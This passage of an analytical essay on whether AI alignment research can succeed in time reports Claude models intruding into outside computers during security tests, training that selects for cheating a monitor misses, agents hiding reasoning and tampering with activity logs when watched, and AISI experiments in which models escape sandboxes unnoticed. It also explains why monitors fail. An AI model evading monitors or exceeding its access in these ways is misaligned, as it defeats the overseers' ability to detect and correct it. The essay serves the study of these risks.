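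Feedback from real incidents can also be slow. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computers during security tests. An outside contractor had built the tests and mistakenly connected them to the internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. By comparison, British physicists misinterpreted ZETA's neutrons for less than four months.

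### Low risk, by what measure?

Anthropic's overall risk ratings have not followed the sandbox figures. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) called the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting on their own "very low, but not fully negligible". The security incidents made Anthropic less certain, and its *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 (2026) raised the rating to "low". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2, although the sandbox figure had fallen by more than nine-tenths. Anthropic attached no probabilities to these words, so outsiders can't tell how large the increase was.

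METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case for the "low" rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with the rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report, so it provided little independent check.

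If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for such research.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on them. Machine translation also had a crude automatic score, but readers could check the translations themselves.

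### Training as selection

Training can select for hidden misbehaviour much as a drug selects for resistant cells in a tumour, without the model planning it. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its answers and an automatic monitor catches nine out of ten of these cheats. The developer penalises every cheat caught, until the model stops producing the kind the monitor can detect. The share of answers flagged falls from 9% to zero, but about 1% still contain cheating that the monitor misses. If those answers score well, further training will make them more common.

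Developers have much more control over this process than doctors have over a tumour. They can stop training, keep some tests out of it, and go back to an earlier copy of the model, whereas doctors cannot return a patient's HIV to an earlier form. Today's models therefore get a "partly" on the condition that there is no opponent that adapts.

A capable model can also adapt without further training, by detecting that it is being watched. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it. AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to. Some of OpenAI's agents also tried to tamper with records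 of their own activity, but their written reasoning was still transparent. The evidence so far shows a growing ability to evade monitors, but much less sign of a settled tendency to do so. Systems far more capable than people get a "no" because they would presumably be much better at evading monitors.

### Can weaker models stand in for stronger ones?

NASA could test Apollo's heat shield under real conditions with nobody on board. A comparable test of alignment would give a powerful model a real opportunity to take control, and no one could run that test safely. Developers test weaker models instead, and infer from them how stronger ones will behave.

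Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this kind of inference. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's newer models are unlikely to have a severe, widespread fault that nobody has noticed. This is reasonable if the newer models are similar to the earlier ones and the company trained them in similar ways. METR (2026) found that the abilities of Mythos 5 were consistent with a roughly steady trend. But Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

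One capability that matters for monitoring seems to have jumped. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down its working. The best earlier model could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in November 2026, could solve ones that would take about forty. Monitors often read a model's written reasoning for signs of what it is planning, and a model that can work out more without writing can also plan more without the monitor seeing it. A monitor that passed its tests on earlier models might therefore fail on this one.

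Human-level AI is an uneven test stage because models can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Testing it may have the same limit as HIV research on chimpanzees, which could catch the virus but did not develop AIDS, since a model too weak to take control can't show what it would do if it could. Tests on weaker models are still good at revealing faults, as the simulations of the July incident were, but much worse at establishing that a stronger model has none.

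### An alarm that works half the time

Partial success in alignment is already useful. Customers want models that follow instructions, so companies have a commercial reason to fund that part of the work. But a bad translation usually does little harm, while a single failure of a powerful AI system might do great harm.

In another AISI experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. It still refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

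Suppose a model makes five independent attempts to escape, each with a 45% chance of succeeding unnoticed, and the monitor catches all the others. The chance that the monitor catches at least one attempt is 98%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 95%. The monitor is a useful alarm if people can undo an escape, because it will almost certainly alert them to the fault, but it is nearly useless if one escape is enough for a catastrophe. Anthropic makes a similar argument about reversible harm, expecting a misaligned model to try more than once and be caught.

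### When AI does the research

The best reason to expect alignment to turn out differently from the seven historical cases is that AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. In none of those cases could the thing being studied do research on the solution.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development on AI at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps as much as three times. But AI is not yet replacing the researchers, and METR (2026) thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

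The results in mathematics have been more dramatic. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In October the company released a computer-checkable AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about the limits of computation. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours.

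An estimate of the chance of these results based on how often people used to settle famous conjectures would have been far too low. A base rate for alignment drawn from the historical cases could be misleading in the same way, because people did nearly all the research in those cases.

### What a proof checker can settle

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It works the same way whether or not the author is honest, so people can rely on a proof from an AI they don't trust. They only have to check that the theorem means what they think it means. Some questions in alignment could be settled this way, but most of the important ones can't yet.

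| Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Does a sandbox's software meet its written specification? | A proof checker |
| Would honesty be the winning strategy in a debate between two AIs? | A proof checker, given a mathematical definition of the debate and its judge |
| Can a method find a fault that researchers planted in a model? | An experiment, because they know the answer |
| How often does a model misbehave in tests? | A count, though the model may recognise the tests |
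| Do a model's instructions express what people really want? | Human judgment |
| Will a model behave well once it could take control? | Nothing that is safe to try |

AI will probably speed up work on the first few questions the most. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with a checkable result, mainly because it did well at a task based on training a small language model quickly. METR had earlier found that Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on a more open-ended research task.

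This difference may favour research that makes AI more capable over research that makes it safe, because it is easier to tell that a language model trains faster or scores higher than that it has the right goals. But some safety work also consists of long, well-defined tasks. When Anthropic widened its search for security incidents to 481 million transcripts, a simple scan picked out 9.2 million and Claude reviewed them. One person working full time would have needed about 77 years to do that review at a minute per transcript.

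### A race between two waiting times

Faster research helps only if a solution arrives before people need it. Suppose that a solution arrives at random, at an average rate of *a* per year. The need for it, meaning the first system that could do irreversible harm, arrives at a rate of *b* per year. The chance that a solution has not arrived after *t* years is *e*^(−*at*), and the chance that the need has not arrived is *e*^(−*bt*). To find the chance that the solution comes first, multiply the rate at which it arrives at each moment by the chance that the need has not yet arrived, and add up over all times:

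∫ *a* *e*^(−*at*) *e*^(−*bt*) d*t* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If, to use invented figures, a solution takes 20 years to arrive on average and the need for it takes 5, then *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.2, so the chance of solving the problem first is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. If AI makes the search for a solution four times as fast, *a* rises to 0.2 and the chance to 50%. If AI also makes the need arrive four times as fast, the chance returns to 20%, and the average time until one of the two arrives falls from the original four years to one. If AI instead makes alignment research 1.5 times as fast and the need arrive three times as fast, the chance is only 11%.

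The formula assumes that a solution exists, that developers will use it, and that it is equally likely to arrive in any year, however long people have been searching. If alignment takes two breakthroughs, one after the other, with an average wait of ten years for each, the chance of a solution arriving before it is needed falls from 20% in the original example to 11%. The formula also treats the arrival of the solution and the arrival of the need as independent, but a partial solution could bring the need closer by making powerful systems easier to sell.

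The formula also counts a solution that arrives a day late as worthless. If the need develops gradually, people may still have time to find one. If the harm becomes irreversible only five years after the first dangerous system appears, the chance of a solution in time rises from 20% to 38%. The United States has had much longer than five years to find a permanent site for its nuclear waste, because spent fuel can be stored in casks in the meantime.

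A deliberate delay has the same effect in the formula, if alignment research continues at full speed. With a delay of *d* years before the need can arrive, the chance of solving the problem first becomes

1 − *e*^(−*ad*) × *b* / (*a* + *b*)

| Average wait for a solution | Average wait for the need | Chance with no delay | Chance with a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 5 years | 20% | 28% |
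| 5 years | 5 years | 50% | 66% |
| 5 years | 1¼ years | 20% | 46% |

Speeding up both kinds of research equally doesn't change the chance of success by itself, but it makes a delay much more valuable, because alignment researchers can do four times as much work in the two years. The delay would help less if they needed new, more powerful models and couldn't get them because of it.

Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training to improve safety after the recent incidents. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies have signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development (DW11, 2026, *DW11's Shortform*). Researchers could look for an alignment method without anyone's permission, but a long delay would require competing companies, and probably several governments,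 to agree.
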